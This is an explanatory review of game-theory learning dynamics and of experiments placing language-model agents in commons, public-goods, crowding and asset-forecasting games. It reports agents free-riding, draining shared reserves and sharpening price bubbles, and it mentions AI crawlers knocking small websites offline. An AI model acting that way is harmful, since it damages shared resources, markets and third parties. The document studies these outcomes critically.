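These theorems show that hard games exist, but not how common they are. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) compares noughts and crosses with chess. Noughts and crosses has 765 positions, and children soon find the equilibrium, a draw. Chess has about 10^47 positions, and nobody knows its equilibrium.

To study typical complicated games, Galla and Farmer drew payoffs at random for two players with 50 possible moves each. Each player keeps a score for every move, based on what that move would have earned against the opponent's recent play. Players become more likely to choose higher-scoring moves, and old results gradually count for less. Experimental economists have found that such rules describe human learning in simple games reasonably well.

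In some games both players' strategies settled down. In others they cycled or moved chaotically, and in the chaotic games a tiny difference at the start eventually led to completely different play. A move could be popular for a while and then almost disappear, with the probability of playing it falling as low as 10^−72. Play usually settled when players had short memories and the game was close to zero-sum, but usually did not when they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated or moderately opposed. Earnings in the chaotic games changed little for long periods and then fluctuated violently, a pattern Galla and Farmer compare to financial markets.

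In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended the model to larger groups. They could simulate only small cases, because ten players with ten moves each need a payoff table with 100 billion entries, so they used mathematical approximations for the rest. The range of conditions under which everybody settles on a single outcome shrinks as players join, and appears to vanish as their number goes to infinity. Play then becomes chaotic if the players' payoffs are opposed, or settles on one of many possible outcomes if they are aligned.

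A rough argument for why the stable range shrinks is that forgetting pulls a player back towards an even mix of moves equally strongly in a group of any size, while the disturbance from other players grows with their number. Whenever another player changes strategy, the moves with the highest payoff can change too. If these disturbances are independent, four other players cause about twice as much disturbance as one, and a hundred cause about ten times as much. To settle down, players in larger groups therefore have to forget faster or respond less to differences in payoff. Either change makes them worse at using what they have learned.

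### Ordinary games, cleverer players and easier targets

Unlike random games, many real games have a structure that makes learning easy. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) applied similar learning rules to every type of game with two players and two moves. The table shows what usually happens when players respond quickly to differences in payoff.

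| What the players want | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one has a move that is better whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma | They settle near the only equilibrium |
| Both prefer to make the same choice | Stag hunt | They settle on one of two equilibria |
| Both prefer to make different choices | Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve | They settle on one of two equilibria |
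| One wants to match and the other wants to differ | Matching pennies | They cycle or behave chaotically |

If all payoffs are independent random numbers, only one such game in eight is of the last type. The pumping farms and the stag hunt over weapons belong to the types that settle. So planners can often predict a bad outcome quite accurately, as in a social dilemma, and an outcome they cannot predict may do them little harm. Players find it hardest to predict one another where they gain by outguessing each other, as in markets, contests and crowded places.

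Another fair objection is that the simulated players are much simpler than strategic planners. Somebody who noticed that a rival's play followed a cycle could exploit it, and the cycle might then disappear. Galla and Farmer accept this for simple cycles. In high-dimensional chaos, however, nobody could collect enough data to find the pattern, and they conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, though they tested only one family of learning rules. Pangallo and colleagues point out that sophisticated forecasting takes resources, and that a mixture of sophisticated and simple players can produce complicated behaviour. A planner who tried to calculate the equilibrium directly would instead run into the hardness results.

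Perhaps the best reply is that players don't need a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends a move to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Traffic lights do this at a crossroads, and at El Farol a weekly lottery could choose the 59 people who go. Simple learning rules can lead to similar patterns without a signal. A player's regret is how much better they would have done by sticking to one move throughout. If everyone uses a rule that reduces average regret to zero, the long-run record of play resembles a slightly weaker form of correlated equilibrium. According to Communications of the ACM, two players with a million strategies each may need only about 100 rounds to come close to a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game, while in other games the same method leads to a weaker equilibrium.

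This helps a planner who wants to know roughly how well the group will do on average. It helps much less with forecasting next week, because play may be chaotic from day to day even while its average converges, as Milionis and colleagues point out. A game can also have many correlated equilibria. At El Farol, the fair lottery is one, and an arrangement in which the same 59 people go every week is another.

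Correlated equilibria are not always easy to find either. The fast methods work when the number of moves is small compared with the description of the game. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Sandholm, 2026) proves that in the broader class of polytope games, even an approximate correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. Games that unfold over many turns, like chess or a negotiation, have far too many complete plans to list. In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI model to show that finding a correlated equilibrium of complete plans in such games is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, but is just as hard if the equilibrium may mix only a limited number of combinations of plans. Players in these games can quickly reach cruder equilibria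 by reducing regret, but those equilibria narrow down the possible outcomes even less.

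## What happens when AI systems share a limited resource?

When people in Ostrom's laboratory commons experiments could not talk to each other, they earned between a fifth and a third of the possible yield. Researchers have since put language-model agents into similar games. Unlike with people, they can rerun the same agents and change only one thing, such as how long the agents reason.

In GovSim, an early simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024), groups of agents share a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. Most groups failed to preserve it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups did better when the prompt stated that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount.

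The effect of better reasoning on overuse should depend on whether restraint serves an agent's own interests in the game it is playing. A stronger model could work out for itself what overuse leads to, but users in the n-user commons take too much even when they calculate perfectly.

### Reasoning models that stop contributing

In a public goods game, each agent earns more by keeping its tokens, but the group earns more if everyone contributes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played this game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, where contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. It also received a separate allowance of 20 tokens. If all seven agents share one project, each token contributed returns 0.23 to the contributor and 1.37 to the other six combined.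 Each agent then earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

In each round, the agents also choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend a token from the allowance to give another member one token or to take three away.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
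|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

Llama and GPT-4o answer directly, while o1 and o3-mini first work through a chain of reasoning. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That is correct, and the same calculation leads both farms to pump heavily. But the prompt had not set any goal, so that aim came from o1-mini.

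The o1 models differ from Llama in many ways besides reasoning. The three versions of o3-mini make a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different reasoning settings. Their average contribution rose with more reasoning, which does not fit the paper's title. However, the high setting also had more free-riding and the lowest earnings in the table. Contributions add tokens to the group and rewards only transfer them between agents, so average earnings can fall below 40 only if agents punish one another heavily. Ostrom's volunteers also wasted their gains on punishment when they could fine one another but not talk.

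The high setting and o1-preview each had only one run because of cost, and all these models date from early 2025 or before. The experiment shows that some reasoning models free-ride where simpler models cooperate, but not that more reasoning generally leads to free-riding.

### A reserve that patient users would have kept

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies a case that *Corrupted by Reasoning* does not cover, in which a selfish agent has good reason to hold back. Four copies of a model act as households that share an energy reserve. Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night and has 7.25 to spare from the day, so together they need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full, and regrows fastest at that level.

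The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate, and they saw the reserve's current state but no record of who had taken what. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve regrew. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest, averaged over 24 rounds. A reserve that was always empty would score 100%.

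| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

At the slowest regrowth rate, households nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. They then had to buy power from the grid, and over 90% of these purchases came in the second half of the run. If each household had used only about half a kWh less a night, the reserve could have stayed near its most productive level.

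To test whether selfishness explains the loss, the researchers calculated how purely selfish households would behave. Households that valued service in each round at 95% of service in the round before would have kept the reserve, while those that valued it at 90% would have drained it about as badly as the models did. The difference compounds, so service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% of its present value at the first rate but only 35% at the second.

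So the agents behaved like impatient planners, and this hurt the same four households that drained the reserve. But an agent that misunderstood how the reserve regrows might behave the same way, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The calculation is also approximate, because it covers only households that stick to fixed proportions and assumes that the game goes on forever.

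Better planning could help in this commons because even a selfish agent, if patient, would have good reason to hold back. The researchers tested this by raising the models' reasoning effort when the resource regrew most slowly. Gemini's shortfall dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, while GPT's and Grok's did not improve. Even Gemini's average reserve eventually fell below its most productive level.

### Paying the same share whatever the risk

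A group of agents can also succeed without much planning. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 unless the catastrophe strikes, which is worth 36 on average when the risk is 10% but only 4 when it is 90%. The group should therefore pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 when it is above.

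The table shows the average amount each player paid when all six were copies of the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
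| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk to protect against. Stating the goal stopped most of these payments, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. The columns without risk are the better test, because a very cautious player might pay even at 10% risk.

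Outside the game, the researchers also asked the agents which of two plans would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their payments in the game stayed about the same. By contrast, when people played the original version of this game, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

Groups of Gemini agents reached the target in every game, but this does not by itself show skilful cooperation, because agents following a fixed rule of paying 2 units every round would do equally well. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually pays its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. The Gemini agents had left no margin, so a single missing payment of 2 units could put everybody's savings at risk.

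The researchers also placed single agents among five scripted partners in 1,000 games. The agents played perfectly in only 186 games, and in all 186 the best strategy happened to be taking an equal share. Calling a group of language models a population of strategic planners may therefore be an overstatement. In this game, fixed rules would describe the behavior of several of them quite well.

### What happens when users copy whoever earns most

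Outside the laboratory, people choose which AI system to use and what to ask of it, and they may change their minds after seeing how others do. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated these choices in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using several synonyms for each. The model described its strategy in words, then turned it into a short program. They collected 9,216 programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

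Programs take very little compute to run, so groups could have up to 256 members. In the first game, a public goods game, everyone earned 2 per round if all contributed and 1 if nobody did. In the second, at least half of the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, members shared a stock that regrew, and each took either a full share or half of one. If everybody took a full share in the same round, the stock was permanently gone.

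The researchers first mixed selfish and collective programs from the same model. In the public goods game, results collapsed for Claude's and GPT's programs when only about 40% of the group was collective. Gemini's programs did fairly well in that game even when all of them were selfish. But when 64 of Gemini's collective programs shared the regrowing stock, they reached only half the possible range of welfare.

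The next simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After several games, each user looked at one other user and might copy that user's choices. Higher earnings made copying only slightly more likely. The chance was 50% if the two users had earned the same, and 52.5% if the other user had earned more by a tenth of the possible range. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare scaled from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best.

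| | Public goods | Preventing a disaster | Regrowing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Large groups do badly for two reasons. First, a member who contributes 1 to the public good gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Second, large groups are less likely to consist entirely of collective users. If half of all users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance of being grouped only with other collective users, while in a group of 64 the chance is practically zero. All-collective groups do well, and other users copy their members.

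The selfishness in this study came from the prompts, so the study does not show that the models themselves prefer to be selfish. The users copy what has worked rather than planning for what will happen when everyone else does the same. The study shows that competition between users could spread selfish instructions even if few people wanted that at the start.

Huynh and colleagues made a similar calculation but found that a larger population did better. They kept the groups at six and varied the size of the population, whereas Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and varied the size of the groups. In a population of six, agents can compare themselves only with members of their own group, where whoever contributes least always earns most, so Qwen came out ahead. In a population of 30, they could also copy members of more successful groups, and Gemini's equal share won at moderate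 and high risk. Cooperation may therefore benefit from a larger population but suffer in larger groups.

Another case, from outside the laboratory, involves crawlers, programs that AI developers use to download web pages for training data. Willis and colleagues mention in their introduction that crawlers competing for data from small code-hosting websites took some of these sites down by flooding them with traffic. Each developer gains the pages it downloads, while the site and its other visitors bear nearly all of the load. Presumably nobody wanted this result, since a site that is down is useless to a crawler too. Willis and colleagues mention the case only briefly and don't say how many developers were involved or whether they saw the problem coming. The crawlers may also have been simple programs, in which case the companies that ran them did any planning.

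### Seven small models and one crowded resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment using a crowding game much like the minority game. In each round, seven agents decide whether to use a resource that has room for between one and six of them. If there is room for all who try, they each score +1 and those who hold back score −1. If too many try, the resource overloads and the scores are reversed.

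The agents are GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by present standards. Each model receives a string of digits showing how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds, with no description of the game, and predicts the next digit. Outside code uses this prediction to calculate the probability the model assigns to there being room.

The code then applies the agent's disposition, a number between 0 and 1. If the model implies a 70% chance of room, an agent with disposition 1 tries with a probability of 70%. An agent with disposition 0 does the opposite and tries with a probability of 30%. Learning adjusts the disposition in small steps and never changes the model. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication.

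| Level | Models | Learning | Tribes of agents with similar dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes, added by outside code |

When there was room for fewer than half of the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When there was room for well over half, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. Johnson explains this crossover by the size of the tribes. Level 5 agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three, plus one loner, and the resource is safe from overload if it has room for a whole tribe.

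Agents in level 1 do not use a model's forecast. Each tries with a probability equal to the capacity divided by seven, the number of agents, so average demand exactly matches capacity. Setting this probability requires knowing both numbers, and agents in the other levels know neither. This gave level 1 an advantage unrelated to its simplicity. The next table uses the standard formula for independent choices to compare level 1 with seven agents that each toss a fair coin.

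| Room for | Overloads in level 1 | Overloads with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 26% | 94% |
| 2 agents | 32% | 77% |
| 3 agents | 35% | 50% |
| 4 agents | 36% | 23% |
| 5 agents | 36% | 6% |
| 6 agents | 34% | 1% |

The coin tossers do worse than level 1 when there is room for up to three agents and better when there is room for four or more. This is the same crossover near half capacity, and it appears even without intelligence or tribes, whenever about half of the agents try regardless of the capacity. Johnson's figures suggest that this is roughly what happened. With room for one, level 5 overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, and with plenty of room the average number that tried stayed around three or four. Tribes may still explain the smaller differences between levels 4 and 5.

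Johnson also reports that some agents benefit from scarcity. When the resource had room for one agent, the level 5 agents that followed their model's forecast won 84% of rounds. But an agent that uses the resource wins only if there is no overload, and only 8.5% of rounds had none. So at least about nine in ten of these wins came from staying away from the resource.

We can therefore learn little about intelligence from the experiment. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) comes closer to testing it, using larger commercial models whose prompts explain the rules and ask them to maximise their payoff. With four agents and room for two, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that decided by tossing coins would overload it in 31.25%.

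Planners, however, should be compared with the game's equilibrium rather than with coin tossing. An agent that holds back wins only if the others overload the resource, so the scoring encourages everyone to try too often. If all four agents try with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is about 65%, and the resource overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this overload rate, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. As at El Farol, there is also an equilibrium in which the same agents try every time and the resource never overloads, but the agents had no way to agree on which ones.

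Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the larger and smaller models may have played under different conditions. This matters because the prompts also gave agents personalities, which had a large effect. When three larger models shared a resource with room for one, optimists overloaded it 89% of the time and cautious agents 25%.

The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The resource has room for two agents, so every overload involves at least three of the four, and the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their runs with four larger models in a cluster of 42 agents that averages 21%. Both numbers cannot be right unless they come from different runs. The claim that larger models do worse in crowding games needs a better controlled experiment.

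### Do these agents have anything at stake?

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, raise an objection that applies to the whole field. Cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can conflict, but language models learn to predict text, and a predictor neither gains nor loses from the events it describes. On this view, an agent in a commons game has no interests of its own and acts out a script about people who do. Downes and colleagues expect better reasoning to move such an agent towards whatever the stated incentives reward, whether cooperation or defection.

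In one study, 540 agents from three model families drew supplies from a common store, in groups of four, for eight periods. In one version, each agent began with a reserve of 50, lost 20 every period, and dropped out if it ran out. To survive, it needed to request at least 13.75 a period on average, and it could have had up to 36. Between 22% and 32% of the agents still ran out, depending on the model. None of the agents that answered questions afterwards planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did.

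This looks like a script about saving a shared resource, although the experiment contained no real commons, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. The store met every request in full and could not collapse, so no agent's request affected any other agent. There was nothing to free-ride on, so the absence of free riders proves little. The agents that ran out are more interesting because they failed at the one task that mattered for them, though they may just have miscalculated.

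The objection is mainly aimed at experiments that use language models as stand-ins for people, and it is strongest there. It is weaker if we want to know how AI systems will behave when people put them to work. A system that manages a household's electricity has no more at stake than one in a simulation, but the household can still run out of power. A system can also plan strategically without feelings or interests of its own, as long as it has a goal, which a user can provide.

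How much the objection weakens a study therefore depends on where the goal came from. It barely weakens the study by Willis and colleagues, where the users set the attitude and then copied whoever earned more. *Draining the Energy Commons* also gave its agents a clear goal, but they pursued it badly. Their lack of stakes might explain why they neglected the future. In that case the study is weaker evidence about planners in general, but its warning about such agents in real energy systems still stands. The same applies to Mori and Johnson's agents, although the problems with that experiment's design are more serious. Johnson's small models have no goals, and outside code supplies the scores and the learning. The objection hardly affects those results, but for the same reason they are weak evidence about planning.

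*Corrupted by Reasoning* is more open to doubt because its prompts set no goal. The free-riding by o1-mini fits what Downes and colleagues predict, since the payoffs reward it, but the model may also have learned it from textbooks. Gupta and colleagues left the payoffs out of their commons game partly because a model may recall a strategy from its training instead of working one out. With instructions to look after the group, o1-mini might have behaved quite differently.

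Huynh and colleagues' results are the best evidence for the objection. Agents that pay to prevent a catastrophe that cannot happen, and that can identify which plan earns more but do not follow it, seem to be following a script. But the script is not fixed, since one sentence about the goal removed most of the pointless payments in three of the four models that made them.

Downes and colleagues propose a more direct test. It would compare ordinary language models, agents whose gains and losses carry over from one round to the next, and agents trained on the consequences of their own choices in games with other agents. They predict that only the third group would show the mix of cooperators, free riders and punishers found in human groups.

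## What happens when AI systems trade with one another or see one another cheat?

Agents that share an energy reserve affect one another by draining it, whereas traders affect one another through the price. Because the price depends partly on what traders expect it to be, each trader has a reason to predict the others' forecasts, as in the number-guessing game.

### A price made out of forecasts

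Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put language models into a laboratory market that Cars Hommes and colleagues had designed for people and described in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Six participants play financial advisers and forecast the price of a share over 50 periods. They do not trade. A computer turns their forecasts into a price:

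price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, which is 60 again. This is the share's fundamental value. Participants do not see the formula or one another's forecasts, but they know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can calculate the fundamental value as 3/0.05.

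A forecaster earns up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy, and nothing if the forecast misses by 7 or more. Someone who is right about what the share is worth but wrong about the other forecasters can therefore lose most or all of those points. If all six keep forecasting 70, the price is 69.5 and everyone earns nearly the maximum. If one of them switches to forecasting 60, the price falls only to 67.9. That forecaster earns nothing, while the other five still earn about 1,190 each. The best forecast when the other five keep forecasting 70 is 69.4. Each step of reasoning in the guessing game lowered the answer by a third, but a step here removes only about a twentieth of the mispricing.

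A bubble still requires optimistic forecasts. A price of 300 lasts only if the forecasts average 312, and it rises only if they average more. Five of the six human groups were optimistic enough to produce a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. In four of those five, the price grew faster than it would in a rational bubble, where buyers earn only a fair return. Hommes and colleagues concluded that participants were chasing trends and that people in the same group tended to settle on the same strategy.

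### Fifteen models and three kinds of market

Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with six copies of the same model. The table compares some of the 15 models with people. The program rejected forecasts above 1,000, so no price could exceed 955.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
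| People | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 | no bubble | no bubble |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | no bubble | no bubble |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | no bubble | no bubble |

Five models formed bubbles. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60. The other seven, including GPT-4o Mini, never formed a bubble, but most of their forecasts were systematically wrong.

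A bubble seems to require a model that is good enough at mathematics to extrapolate a curve, but not so good that it calculates the fundamental value and keeps trading at it. The model must also take the risk of trading on its extrapolation. This pattern is loose, since there were only 15 models and o3, one of the stronger ones, formed a bubble in every run.

A test with a single model is more convincing. Qwen3-14B, whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on or off, formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the model was told to look for accelerating trends with reasoning still off, bubbles returned in about half of the runs. For this model, more reasoning made the collective outcome worse. A better reasoner might have recognised the fundamental value, but it would also have needed the others to forecast that value.

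### The same six models, fifty times

Next, the researchers put six different models into one market. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles in markets made up only of copies of themselves. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed near 60, and Gemma and R1-Llama had made biased forecasts without forming bubbles. The researchers ran this mixed market 50 times, changing only the random numbers that the models use to generate text.

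| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Little movement, usually near 60 | 30% |
| Some swings but no bubble | 18% |
| A bubble, with large swings only in the first half | 30% |
| A bubble, with large swings only in the second half | 12% |
| A bubble, with large swings in both halves | 10% |

A bubble formed in 26 of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. In six runs, the bubble came after 25 fairly calm periods. Testing each model separately would not have been enough to predict whether this market would have a bubble.

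The researchers also repeated the experiment with less random model answers. Bubbles appeared in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest randomness setting and about 40% of runs at the middle one, so the variation between runs does not depend on very erratic forecasts. But these results come from only one mixture of models, and markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other model formed a bubble every time.

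The price rose well above 660, so the steady models, Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, must have changed their behaviour. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could have reached only about 660, even with the other four forecasting the limit of 1,000.

### How a good forecaster makes a bubble sharper

Saxena and colleagues placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how its forecasts changed. In both cases, the added model forecast 60 at first, then switched to following the trend after forecasting 60 earned it little.

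GPT-5 Mini changed its method gradually, first averaging the fundamental value with the trend and later dropping the fundamental value altogether. Gemini soon began to reason about how the other participants made their forecasts, predicted their next forecasts, and based its own on them. It earned an average of 536 points a period, compared with 388 for each Qwen agent in its markets. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, less than the 406 for the Qwen agents alongside it.

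| Sixth forecaster | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini made the bubbles shorter and sharper, mainly because prices fell faster after the peak. GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise. The difference between 6.1 and 6.6 periods is small, so the evidence that Gemini sped up the crash is stronger than the evidence that it sped up the boom.

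As a good strategic planner should, Gemini noticed that its first strategy was failing, modelled the other participants and chose a better response to them. But in this market a forecast also moves the price. Suppose the five Qwen agents forecast 600. If the sixth participant also forecasts 600, the price is 574. If it forecasts 60, the price is 489. Sticking to 60 would therefore keep the price about 15% lower. Gemini had no reason to consider this effect on the others, because it earned points only for accuracy. None of the six set out to create a bubble, but Gemini, the most skilful planner, made it more severe by adapting well.

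Competition could make this worse. If users chose forecasting models by their earnings and copied one another, as in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, they would probably replace GPT-5 Mini with Gemini, removing the model that was steadying the market.

Gemini's advantage came partly from what it already knew. It sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions, and it could identify the original experiment when asked. Markets made up only of Gemini traders may also have stayed at 60 partly because Gemini remembered the answer. However, o3 also recognised the experiment and still formed bubbles. Gemini's prior knowledge matters more for whether it could have worked everything out by itself than for what capable traders do to a market, since experienced human traders also bring knowledge from elsewhere.

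### Why other AI traders looked calmer than people

Earlier experiments were more reassuring. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran an auction in which 20 copies of a model bought and sold shares for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5%. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so the fundamental value was 14 throughout. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same auction with 20 periods and 14 models, most of them different. The table shows the typical gap between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

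| Traders | Study | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |

In the earlier study, every model stayed much closer to the fundamental value than people did. In the later one, some models mispriced the share badly, including Llama 3.1 70B, whose successor priced it almost perfectly. So the calm markets in the 2025 study depended a good deal on which models the researchers picked.

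Mixing models also affected prices in the auctions. When Henning and colleagues put six models into the same market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a noticeable bubble in the third. Ouyang and Sui found that pairing a model with a steady one often reduced mispricing, but some pairs mispriced the asset about as badly as the more bubble-prone model did alone.

The market rules probably explain part of the difference too. A trader in the auction who thinks 20 is too much for a share worth 14 can sell to somebody who disagrees, and everybody knows that each share will fetch 14 at the end. In the forecasting market, nobody can make money by betting against the price, and no final payment ties it to 60. But people produced large bubbles under both sets of rules, so the rules can't explain the whole difference.

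The studies also define a bubble differently. Ouyang and Sui count any period with a price above 14, whereas Saxena and colleagues require a price of five times the fundamental value. By the looser definition, GPT-4o Mini formed a bubble in the forecasting market too, since its average peak was 95.

The agents in the auction often seemed to speculate deliberately. Ouyang and Sui had them write down their plans before each order, and another model scored these notes. When the price was above 14, agents were more likely to write that the share was overvalued and that they meant to resell it in time, much like the hedge fund managers of 1999. Language models do not always give the real reason for what they do, so the notes are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments that changed the agents' instructions. Telling all the agents to concentrate on fundamental value made bubbles smaller,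 and encouraging them to ride the bubble made bubbles larger. A firm can therefore steady its own trading agent, although in the forecasting market the steadier model earned less.

### Trading agents with real money

The experiment's market is very small, with only six forecasters. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two or three agents haggling over a price are too few to produce society-level patterns such as complex market dynamics, and six is not many more. Each forecaster controls a sixth of the price, but hardly any real trader has that much influence. Real markets also have news, people, regulators, and investors who can profit by correcting a price.

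Adding traders would make a market steadier if their errors were independent and cancelled out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites earlier research in which ten AI forecasters in one prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. An average correlation of about 0.68 between their errors would produce this result, and at that correlation a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5. A large population of similar agents may therefore behave more like a small group.

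The best record of deployed agents comes from a company that runs them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts, each managed by a copy of the same Qwen model. They traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with their owners' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour. Only 16% of accounts ended with a profit, though a 2.3% fee on every trade caused some of the losses.

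Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. But the accounts made about 300,000 transactions in total, or roughly 100 every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time were not unusual. The accounts' holdings also became more alike. On average, two accounts had 30% of their combined tokens in common early on and 47% later. However, the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token, which would make holdings more alike even if the agents ignored one another.

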